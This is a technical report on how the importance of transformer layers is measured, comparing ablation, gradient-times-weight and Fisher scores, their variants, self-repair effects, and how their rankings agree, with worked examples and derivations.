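# Which layers of a large language model carry its capability: ablation, gradient-times-weight and Fisher scores, and whether they agree

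## What could it mean for a layer to be important?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist mostly of layers that share the same design. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give 12 to 96 layers as the usual range and note that recent models can have more. Each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so each layer computes something different.

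Some layers may therefore matter more than others, and researchers have devised scores to rank them. The scores compared here come from removing a layer, multiplying its weights by their gradients, and computing a statistical quantity called Fisher information. Experiments can show whether the rankings agree, but whether they should agree depends on which of several meanings of "important" we use.

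### A stack that adds

This report covers decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which then passes through the layers in order. In each layer, an attention sublayer brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then an MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

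A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, $h_l$ is the vector that leaves it, and $f_l$ stands for everything the layer computes, attention and MLP together. Layers count from 0, so $h_{-1}$ is the embedding. The usual name for this running vector is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised; *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to the fact that layers add to their input. If one writes the formula out for all $L$ layers, the final vector is a plain sum:

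$$h_{L-1} = h_{-1} + f_0(h_{-1}) + f_1(h_0) + \dots + f_{L-1}(h_{L-2})$$

The addition makes it possible to skip a layer. If $f_k$ is set to zero, layer $k$ passes its input on unchanged, so $h_k = h_{k-1}$. The next layer still receives a vector of the right length, because every layer's input and output have the same number of entries. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) point out in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* that removing a layer from a network without this addition would probably make the network break down completely, since that layer would have been the only connection between the layers on either side.

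We can also count the routes a signal can take through the network. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) does this for the same design in convolutional networks, an older family used mostly for images. A signal can go through or around each block, so a stack of three blocks has $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ routes from input to output. Deleting one block leaves four. A plain chain has only one route, and deleting any block destroys it.

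Even the path that skips every layer contributes to a model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the output step. It can predict only from the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Everything a model does beyond that comes from its layers.

That a model still runs without a layer does not make the removal harmless. The sum above looks like a list of independent contributions, but each term depends on the terms before it. Write $h'$ for the stream in a model that lacks layer $k$. The change in the final vector is then

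$$h_{L-1} - h'_{L-1} = f_k(h_{k-1}) + \sum_{l>k}\big[f_l(h_{l-1}) - f_l(h'_{l-1})\big]$$

Removing a layer changes the final residual stream in two ways. The layer's own output is missing, and all the later layers compute something different because their input has changed. The second effect can be far larger than the first or can partly cancel it. A layer may also matter because it removes information from the stream. Information stays there until some layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this, freeing space for later use.

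The simple formula does not hold for every recent design. In "attention residuals", which *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) develops further, each sublayer receives a selected mixture of earlier outputs instead of a running sum. Removing a layer from such a model removes one of the outputs available for selection, which is different from removing a term from a running sum. The results below are for the standard design unless otherwise noted.

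### Loss, gradient and calibration data

The standard measure of how well a model performs is its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens of a text. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69; at one in a hundred, it is 4.61. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better for both. An average loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among seven tokens.

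A fixed rise in loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor (0.1 more loss is about 10.5% more perplexity), so on a given text the two measures rank a model's layers in the same order. But Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn that perplexity is very sensitive to how a model splits text into tokens, which makes it a poor measure for comparing models with different tokenizers.

People usually use "capability" to mean something like the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, rather than its loss. A common test is MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The probability of the right answer can fall a good deal, raising the loss, while that answer is still the most probable option and accuracy stays the same. So a layer can look important when measured by loss but unimportant when measured by accuracy.

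The gradient has one entry for each weight, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If the weight increases by a tiny amount, the loss changes by about that amount times the slope. Training uses these slopes to decide which way to move each weight. The backpropagation algorithm computes all of them in one backward pass through the model, so gradient-based scores take little compute. The slopes are calculated at the current weights and may predict the loss badly when the weights change a lot.

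Computing a loss or a gradient requires text. For scoring layers, this is usually a small sample called the calibration data. *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a method for teaching a model a new field without damaging what it already knows, uses 285 exam questions in English and 295 in Chinese. It computes gradients from the loss on the answer token alone, so that the wording of the questions does not affect the result. *GradMAP* (2026), a method for deleting layers, takes its examples from Wikipedia.

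The meaning of the score depends on these choices. A layer that matters only for arithmetic will seem unimportant on a sample that contains none, so "important" on its own is short for "important on this text, by this measure".

### Three questions and one way to compare the answers

Each of the three scores answers a question about a layer.

A layer could be important in the sense that the model performs worse without it. The ablation score measures this as the rise in loss, or the fall in accuracy, when a researcher removes the layer and runs the model on the same text.

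The gradient-times-weight score estimates how the loss would change if all the layer's weights shrank slightly towards zero. It multiplies each weight by its gradient entry and adds up the products over the layer.

A layer could be called important if the model's predictions depend sharply on its weights. The Fisher score measures this by adding up the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight in the layer, so a layer scores high if small changes to its weights would shift the predicted probabilities a lot.

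Gradient-based scores and ablation both describe how a model's loss responds to changes in a layer. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient to a tangent and ablation to a jump. A tangent predicts the effect of a small change well, but removing a whole layer is a large change, so the gradient may not predict its effect accurately.

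The scores also come in different units, so comparing their raw values would be pointless. What one can compare is the order in which they put the layers. The usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score by its rank and then takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. It is 1 if two scores give the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are five layers with invented scores from two methods, rank 1 being the highest:

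| Layer | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

With $n$ layers, no ties, and $D$ for the sum of the last column, the coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6D}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

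The two methods rank different layers as most important (0 and 1) and least important (3 and 4), even though a value of 0.6 suggests fair agreement. An engineer who wanted to delete one layer would therefore choose a different one depending on the method. The value is also weak evidence of agreement with only five layers, because 21 of the 120 possible orders, about one in six, would agree with method A at least this well. Real models have more layers, which makes a coincidence less likely, but two methods can still disagree about which layers matter most and least. The coefficient also ignores the sizes of the scores, so $\rho$ would still be 0.6 if layer 0 scored 600 under method A.

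### Four senses of "carries capability"

If a score ranks layer 12 highest on geography questions, a reader might conclude that the model's knowledge of geography is "in" layer 12. That conclusion could mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A layer could be important in the sense that the model needs it to answer correctly. Abbes and colleagues call this necessity, and it is the sense closest to ablation.

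It could mean that the layer is *sufficient*, given the rest of the model, to produce the right answer. To test this, a researcher might take the layer's output from a run in which the model answers correctly, insert it into a run in which the model fails, and see whether the right answer comes back. A layer can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose layers 10 and 11 can each supply the name of a capital city, and later layers require only one copy. Removing either layer leaves the other in place, so each gets an ablation score near zero, although removing the pair would eliminate the ability. Conversely, a layer that only puts the embeddings into a form later layers can use may be necessary for every task without supplying the answer to any of them.

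Calling a layer important could also mean that it *stores* knowledge. If the association between France and Paris lies in its weights, the right small change to them would make the model name Rome as France's capital and leave other facts alone. A layer can be necessary without storing such facts if it carries information from one token to another. A layer that does store a fact can also score low because the calibration data never required that fact.

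Finally, a layer could be important because it changes a lot when the model learns something new. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text, changes some layers' weights more than others'. Abbes and colleagues call the size of that change plasticity. By definition, plasticity and necessity are separate properties, and in every transformer they tested up to 14 billion parameters, layers that ranked higher in plasticity tended to rank lower in necessity.

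Which sense matters depends on what someone wants to do with the model. People who compress models by deleting layers need to know which ones the model can do without, and care little where knowledge is stored if the smaller model still works. Interpretability researchers, who study how a trained network produces its answers, usually also want to know a layer's role in the computation, and perhaps what it holds. Storage seems the natural concern for people who edit single facts in a model, but *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) notes that some of them choose the layer to edit by gradient-based methods. That choice assumes that high sensitivity shows where the fact can be changed.

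Some fine-tuning work measures one kind of importance and uses it to judge another. In *ADEPT*, Zhang and colleagues remove each layer in turn to find the ones that general knowledge depends on least. They copy those layers, usually four, and train the copies on mathematical or medical text. Each copy's output weights start at zero, so it adds nothing to the stream and the enlarged model behaves exactly like the old one until training begins. Removing a layer measures how necessary it is, but Zhang and colleagues use the result to decide where new learning should go. This assumes that a layer the model can spare is also a good place to learn, which could be false if the layer is dispensable because nothing useful can be done at that depth.

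## How is a layer scored by removing it?

To score layers by ablation, a researcher first runs the model on the calibration data and records the average loss. The next step is to bypass one layer by setting $f_l$ to zero, and to run the model on the same text again. The ablation score is the difference:

$$A_l = \text{loss without layer } l \;-\; \text{loss of the full model}$$

The researcher then puts the layer back and repeats the measurement for the next one. A model with $L$ layers takes $L+1$ evaluations, one for the full model and one with each layer removed, so a 32-layer model takes 33. None of these evaluations requires gradients or training.

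For example, Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured a perplexity of 19.19 on Wikipedia text for GPT-2-Medium, an older model with 24 layers. Removing layer 5 raised it to 20.17. The losses are the logarithms of these perplexities, 2.954 and 3.004, so the layer's score is 0.050. A negative score means the model predicts the text better without the layer.

### What takes the layer's place

Whole layers are usually bypassed, which is also called zero ablation, but people who study smaller parts of a model often replace the output with something other than zero. Mean ablation, for example, replaces the output for each token with the average output over many texts. A bypass removes both this average and the token's deviation from it, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), this helps explain why the two methods capture different notions of importance.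 If a layer adds the same vector to every token and later layers depend on that vector, the bypass score is high, but the mean-ablation score is exactly zero because the average equals the output.

Resample ablation replaces the layer's output with its output on another text, picked at random. The replacement is a real output of the layer, but it carries information about the wrong text.

The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule. The resulting accuracy drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models are close to zero, so replacing a unit's activation with its mean is nearly the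 same as replacing it with zero. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero.

Much of the evidence that the choice of replacement output matters comes from GPT-2. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) searched for the constant output that does the least damage when it replaces a component's real output, a method they call optimal ablation. They tested attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on sentences that end in one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The choice appears to matter much less in Llama-3.1-8B. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five attention heads cut performance on school mathematics problems by about 41% when zeros replaced their outputs and 36% when averages did, a difference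 within the spread between repeated samples. These tests covered parts smaller than a layer, so they only suggest that the ranking of whole layers in newer models is equally stable.

The choice of replacement also matters more when more of the model is replaced. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that results from the three replacements differed by at most seven percentage points when only a few selected components were replaced. When the experiment kept only those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values.

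Another layer can also take the missing layer's place, which Garcia tests in two ways. A replacement copies the weights of, say, layer 7 over those of layer 6, so the model runs layer 7 twice and layer 6 not at all. This tests whether one layer can do another's work. An interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run, and tests whether their order matters. Garcia scores both changes by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predicted probabilities are from the original's.

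The distinction matters in practice for some models. Garcia used each test to choose three layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Perplexity rose by 10.2% when the layers were chosen by interchange and by 48.1% when they were chosen by replacement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were about equal, at 40.3% and 39.1% respectively. A claim that two layers are "equivalent" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the test.

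Zhang and colleagues score the attention and MLP sublayers separately by bypassing one at a time. Bypassing a layer's attention changes the input to its MLP, so the two sublayer scores need not add up to the score of the whole layer.

### What counts as damage

Another measure of damage, besides loss and perplexity, is the KL divergence between the reduced model's predictions and the original's. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024) use this measure in *EvoPress* and found about 64,000 tokens of text enough for a reliable judgment. It requires no correct answers, but it counts every change in the predictions as damage, even an improvement.

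Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prefer accuracy, on the grounds that performance on a task is what ultimately matters. Raw accuracy needs a correction for guessing, since a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets 25% on a four-choice exam. Let $a$ be the full model's accuracy, $a_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. Their score is

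$$R_l = 1 - \frac{\max(a_{-l} - r,\ 0)}{\max(a - r,\ 0)}$$

If the full model gets 65% on a four-choice exam and the model without layer $l$ gets 45%, then $R_l = 1 - 0.20/0.40 = 0.5$. Removing the layer eliminates half of the model's advantage over guessing. The score is 1 if accuracy falls to chance or below, 0 if it stays the same, and negative if it improves. The score is meaningless when the full model does no better than chance.

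Using this score, Hinostroza and colleagues found that a layer's importance varied greatly between tasks, which an average over tasks would hide. Removing layer 14 of the open model OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematics problems and by about 1% on programming tasks. Without its layer 23, Mistral did about 25% better on the mathematics problems and about 6% worse on the programming tasks.

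### Removing more than one layer

Scoring layers one at a time can miss what they do together, as in the earlier example of layers 10 and 11, which can each supply the name of a capital city. Suppose that the model answers geography questions as follows:

| Layers present | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 90% |
| 10 only | 90% |
| 11 only | 90% |
| Neither | 10% |

Each layer scores zero, so an engineer who scored every layer once and deleted the two lowest would lose 80 percentage points.

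Real layers interact in less extreme ways. In GPT-2-Medium, Garcia found that removing layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. If their effects on the loss were independent, removing all three would raise it by 18.0%, but it rose by 22.3%. Removing more layers can also lower perplexity. Sieberling and colleagues report a reduced version of Llama-3-8B with a perplexity of 188.01 on Wikipedia text, which fell to 24.39 when still more layers were deleted. Evidently, some of the layers left in the first reduced model were harmful without the ones already removed.

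A natural remedy is to score the layers again after each deletion. This greedy procedure is the basis of *SLEB* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2024), a method for making models smaller:

1. Bypass each remaining layer in turn and measure the loss.
2. Permanently delete the layer whose absence gives the lowest loss.
3. Repeat with the smaller model until enough layers have gone.

In the geography example, the first round deletes layer 10 without any loss of performance. The second round then gives layer 11 a score of 80 points, so it stays. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed seven layers from OPT-6.7B. When they scored the layers only once, they selected layers 3 to 8 and layer 10, which are almost consecutive. When they rescored after each deletion, they selected layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, in that order. Rescoring takes more computation, with 203 evaluations needed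 to remove seven of 32 layers.

The greedy procedure can miss the best set because it never restores a deleted layer. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a case where the procedure removed layers 27 and 10, for a perplexity of 15.4535, although removing 10 and 11 would have given 15.4279. The difference is tiny here, but it could grow with the number of deletions. Trying every combination is rarely possible. Even when Sieberling and colleagues considered only removing six of the 16 pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama-3-8B, there were 8,008 combinations. Their method makes small random changes to the set of deleted layers and keeps those that help, and it found the best combination after 56 evaluations.

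Greedy removal produces a set of layers to delete. To give each layer a score that takes the others into account, Zhang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine building the model by adding layers one at a time in a random order. A layer's Shapley value is the average improvement at the moment it joins:

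$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ layers, $v(S)$ is the performance of a model that has only the layers in $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the layers in $S$ come before layer $i$. In the geography example, layer 10 adds 80 points when it comes before layer 11, which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise. Its Shapley value is therefore 40. Layer 11's is also 40, so the two values sum to the 80 points that the pair adds.

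Shapley values reveal importance that single ablations miss. They are less useful for deciding which layers to delete, because they can mark two layers as valuable when either one alone could be removed without hurting performance.

These values also take a lot of computation. Calculating them exactly for 32 layers means evaluating $2^{32}$ models, more than four billion, so both groups approximate. Zhang and colleagues, who count attention and MLP sublayers separately, remove at most four sublayers at a time, and only neighbouring ones. That reduces the work for Llama-3-8B's 64 sublayers to about 250 evaluations. They acknowledge that this exaggerates the values but maintain that the order is right. Their method assumes that distant layers interact weakly, so it would miss two distant layers that do the same work. Ding and colleagues instead measure perplexity for a random sample of reduced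 models and train a small neural network to predict it for the rest. This allows for interactions between distant layers, but the accuracy of the values depends on the accuracy of the predictions.

### Self-repair

In the geography example, layer 11 supplies the same answer whether or not layer 10 is present. In real models, later layers often change their output after a removal in a way that offsets part of the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt is about the sport Honus Wagner played and stops just before the word "baseball".

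They measured each sublayer's importance in two ways, both based on the logit of the model's highest-scoring next token, which is the token's raw score before it is converted into a probability. The *direct effect* is the amount the sublayer's own output adds to that logit, with everything else held fixed. To measure the effect of ablation, they replaced the sublayer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, let the change run through all the later layers, and recorded how far the logit fell.

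For most prompts and layers, ablation had a smaller effect than the other measure. This is unexpected, because ablation also disrupts later layers that use the missing output. Outside the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

The difference arises because later layers partly compensate for the ablated one. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention sublayer of layer 18, the attention sublayer of layer 20 began to contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less when the attention output that had raised it was missing. In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a sublayer that directly adds 2.0 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

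Self-repair can change the ranking of the layers because the share it restored varied with depth. A uniform 70% would have left the ranking unchanged. The last layers have few layers after them to compensate for their removal, so ablation tends to understate the direct contribution of middle layers relative to late ones.

Researchers had suspected that such redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

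Newer work confirms that self-repair can hide a component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revisited a well-studied group of attention heads in GPT-2 small. These heads help the model predict "Mary" in a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink. Removing the three main heads reduced the logit advantage of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight backup heads made up for most of the loss, and removing those as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

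Gong and colleagues also proved that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effect as a useless component. Switching from ablation to a gradient-based score would therefore not help tell them apart. Instead, they remove the main heads first and measure which other heads' ablation effects grow. This ranked a true backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

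Self-repair can also happen without a backup. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer's output partly cancels that of the layer just before it, even in ordinary use. The cosine similarity between the two outputs averaged about −0.2. When they changed the strength of the earlier layer's output, the later layer's correction changed accordingly. So when a layer is removed, part of the next layer's correction disappears too, and the final vector changes less than the removed layer's output would suggest. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so results about self-repair may not carry over from one model family to another.

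Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and dispute that models react to damage at all. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, where one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They varied this signal in steps from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, rather than just deleting it. The response was closer to a straight line than to the delayed jump expected from a backup that switches on when the signal fails. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. This opposition was already present in the intact model, and deleting the signal only released it.

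The evidence for this view is limited and comes mainly from one task. The researchers also chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of components that oppose the signal may be unusual. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the same pattern, and the other three may work differently. On either account, a layer with a low ablation score may contribute a great deal to the intact model.

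### States the model never saw in training

Self-repair makes ablation scores understate a layer's contribution, but they could also overstate it. Layer 13, for example, was trained to work with the output of layer 12. If layer 12 is removed, layer 13 receives the output of layer 11 instead, which never happened in training. It may then produce nonsense, and the loss will rise for reasons that have little to do with what layer 12 contributed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model, so zero is not a neutral replacement either.

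Li and Janson call the two sources of damage *deletion*, the loss of information about the text, and *spoofing*, the effect of a replacement that misleads later layers. Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the best constant, can separate them. That constant carries no information about the text, so it deletes as much as a zero does, and any further damage from the zero must come from spoofing. In their GPT-2 small test, spoofing accounted for about 89% of the damage from zeroing for the median component. The figure should be lower in models whose average activations are close to zero.

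Unfamiliar states are common in such experiments, though they do not always matter. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found them when altering a model's activations in several popular ways. They call the change harmless if it does not affect later layers and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model does not normally use. Which applies depends partly on the claim a researcher wants to make. Mean ablation does not fully prevent unfamiliar states either. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an average can fall outside a neuron's natural range for a particular pair of prompts, especially if the neuron's activation barely differs between them.

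One reply is that unfamiliar states are not enough to break the later layers, since a model usually still works after losing a layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that removing any layer but the first caused an almost imperceptible rise in perplexity.

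A low score is good evidence that the model can do without the layer, but a high score is harder to interpret. The first layer, for example, may score high because it does indispensable work, or because removing it gives every later layer an input unlike any it has processed before.

One way to check a high score is to see whether it stays high under a gentler replacement. *Beyond Importance* (2026) does this for factual questions in GPT-2 small. The first layer's MLP ranks highest of 24 groups of components whether the replacement is zeros, averages or values from other prompts. Another check is to compare the score with the effect of an equally large disturbance elsewhere. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), inserting activations at one token position restored 24.3% of a model's stated confidence, while doing the same at the next position restored none, although both moved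 the activations about equally far from normal. A similar test for a layer would be to add a random vector of the same length as the missing output and see whether the loss rises as much as it does when the layer is removed.

The objection matters least when the goal is to make a model smaller. Unless someone retrains the smaller model, it will run in those same unfamiliar states, so the measured loss is the loss it will have in use, whatever the cause.

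## How is a layer scored by multiplying gradients by weights?

Ablating thousands of attention heads or individual neurons, as well as layers, is slow. The gradient-times-weight score estimates the effect of removing a part of the model without ablating it, and one backward pass is enough to score every part.

### A straight-line estimate of removal

Suppose a weight equals 0.5 and its gradient entry is −0.02. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5. If the slope stays the same along the way, the loss changes by −0.02 × −0.5, which is a rise of 0.01. In general, a weight $w$ with gradient $g$ changes by $-w$ when it goes to zero, so the predicted change in loss is $-gw$. For a group of weights, the predictions add up:

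$$L(\text{group at zero}) - L = -\sum_i g_i w_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_i H_{ij} w_j - \dots$$

This is the Taylor expansion of the loss around the current weights. The numbers $H_{ij}$ are second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the weights move. The gradient-times-weight score keeps only the first sum, which takes much less computation. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) reports that an older method based on second derivatives took 30 times as long to score the parts of a network.

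The signed score of a layer is $\sum_i g_i w_i$, and its negative is the estimated ablation score. If a layer's signed score is −0.3, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.3.

In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra prove that $gw$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size, so it measures sensitivity to relative changes. If every weight in a layer shrinks by 1%, the loss changes by about −0.01 times the layer's signed score. Removing the layer's weights is a 100% reduction, and the slope may change over that range.

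### Keeping the sign or dropping it

The idea dates from the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, trimmed the least relevant units from small networks. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it (Reed and Marks, 1999, *Neural Smithing*). To avoid testing every unit, they multiplied its output by an imaginary gate, which is 1 when the unit is present and 0 when absent. The derivative of the error with respect to the gate then approximates the relevance. They kept its sign, so a unit that increased the error got a low score.

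Later methods mostly drop the sign. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, multiply each weight by a gate, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that gate is $gw$. They take the absolute value because they remove weights before training starts, and a weight that raises the loss at that point may become useful once training adjusts it. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, work with convolutional image classifiers and square the product instead.

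*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) extended the method to transformers by placing a gate on each attention head. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied the same score to a language model with 66 billion parameters. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) used products of gradients and weights to choose which heads and MLP neurons to delete from models such as LLaMA-7B. *Shortened LLaMA* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scored each whole layer by adding up the absolute values of these products over all its weight matrices.

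These methods differ in when they discard the sign. Let $p_i(x)$ be the product of gradient and weight for weight $i$ on text $x$, and let a bar stand for the average over texts. The last column of the table gives each score for an invented layer with two weights, scored on two texts. The first weight's products are 4 and −2, and the second's are −3 and −3.

| Variant | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
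| Signed sum | $\sum_i \overline{p_i}$ | −2 |
| Absolute value of each text's sum, then average | $\overline{\lvert \sum_i p_i \rvert}$ | 3 |
| Average over texts, then sum of absolute values | $\sum_i \lvert \overline{p_i} \rvert$ | 4 |
| Absolute value for each weight and text, then average and sum | $\sum_i \overline{\lvert p_i \rvert}$ | 6 |
| Square of the signed sum | $\big(\sum_i \overline{p_i}\big)^2$ | 4 |
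| Sum of squares | $\sum_i \overline{p_i}^{\,2}$ | 10 |

Michel and colleagues add up each text's products and then take the absolute value, a step they call crucial because large positive and negative values from different texts would otherwise cancel out. Kim and colleagues average over the texts first and take absolute values afterwards, which *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes as common practice. Ma and colleagues try two versions. One takes the absolute value of the signed sum for each weight matrix or part of one, and the other takes the absolute value for each weight. Molchanov and colleagues consider both kinds of square, computing them on small batches of images and averaging the results.

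Papers use names like "Taylor importance" for all of these scores, so a reader comparing two published rankings has to check the formulas. In the example, the first weight's products partly cancel across texts, and the two weights' contributions partly cancel each other. Taking absolute values earlier prevents some of this cancellation, so it can raise the score but not lower it.

### The link to ablation

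Each sublayer ends by multiplying a vector by a matrix. In the attention sublayer, that vector collects what the heads have read from earlier tokens, and in the MLP it holds the activations of the hidden neurons. Call the vector $a_t$ for token $t$ and the matrix $W$, and put a gate $m$ on the result, so that the sublayer adds $m\,W a_t$ to the residual stream. Let $\delta_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the sublayer's output at token $t$. With the gate at 1, the slope of the loss with respect to it is

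$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \sum_t \delta_t \cdot (W a_t)$$

The gradient for the matrix entry $W_{ij}$ is $\sum_t \delta_{t,i}\, a_{t,j}$. Multiplying it by the entry itself and adding up over the whole matrix gives

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \sum_{i,j} \delta_{t,i} W_{ij} a_{t,j} = \sum_t \delta_t \cdot (W a_t) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

The signed sum over a sublayer's last matrix exactly equals the slope with respect to the gate, because scaling the matrix scales the output by the same factor. If the sublayer also adds a bias (a fixed vector), the sum must include the bias too. Molchanov and colleagues give the same identity for a gate on a single neuron or image filter.

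Removing the sublayer moves the gate $m$ from 1 to 0, so $-\partial L/\partial m$ at $m = 1$ is the first-order estimate of the sublayer's ablation score. The exact score is the average of $-\partial L/\partial m$ over all gate values between 0 and 1. Because the estimate uses only the value at 1, it fails if the loss hardly changes until the gate is near 0.

In the attention sublayer, another matrix gives the same number. The output for token $t$ is

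$$W_O \sum_s \alpha_{ts} W_V x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the input at token $s$, $W_V$ is the value matrix, $W_O$ is the output matrix, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ts}$ determine how much token $t$ takes from token $s$. The attention weights depend on two further matrices, the query and key matrices, but not on $W_V$. Doubling $W_V$ therefore doubles the output, just as doubling $W_O$ does, and the two matrices have the same signed sum (again counting any biases). This is a case of a more general law. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, proved that the weights entering a neuron and the weights leaving it have equal signed sums if the neuron's activation function is linear or a simple kink at zero, like the widely used ReLU.

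In the MLPs of Llama and many other recent models, the hidden activations are the product of two projections of the input, only one of which passes through a nonlinear function. The matrix for the other projection, called the up matrix, has the same signed sum as the MLP's last matrix.

Adding up the products over all of a layer's matrices therefore counts the attention output twice, and in these models the MLP output too. The double count is accurate for small changes. If $W_V$ and $W_O$ both shrink by 1%, the output shrinks by about 2%, so the loss starts to change twice as fast as it would if only one shrank. But shrinking either matrix to zero removes the whole sublayer, and so does shrinking both. The one-matrix and two-matrix sums are therefore estimates of the same removal's effect that differ by a factor of two, so at least one must be wrong unless both are zero.

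Doubling every contribution would not change the ranking of the layers, but the query and key matrices and the MLP's remaining matrix add separate terms that can. An estimate of the effect of removing a layer should therefore use only the last matrix of each sublayer. Ma and colleagues offer a similar option, reasoning that deleting the last step of a group erases everything the group has computed.

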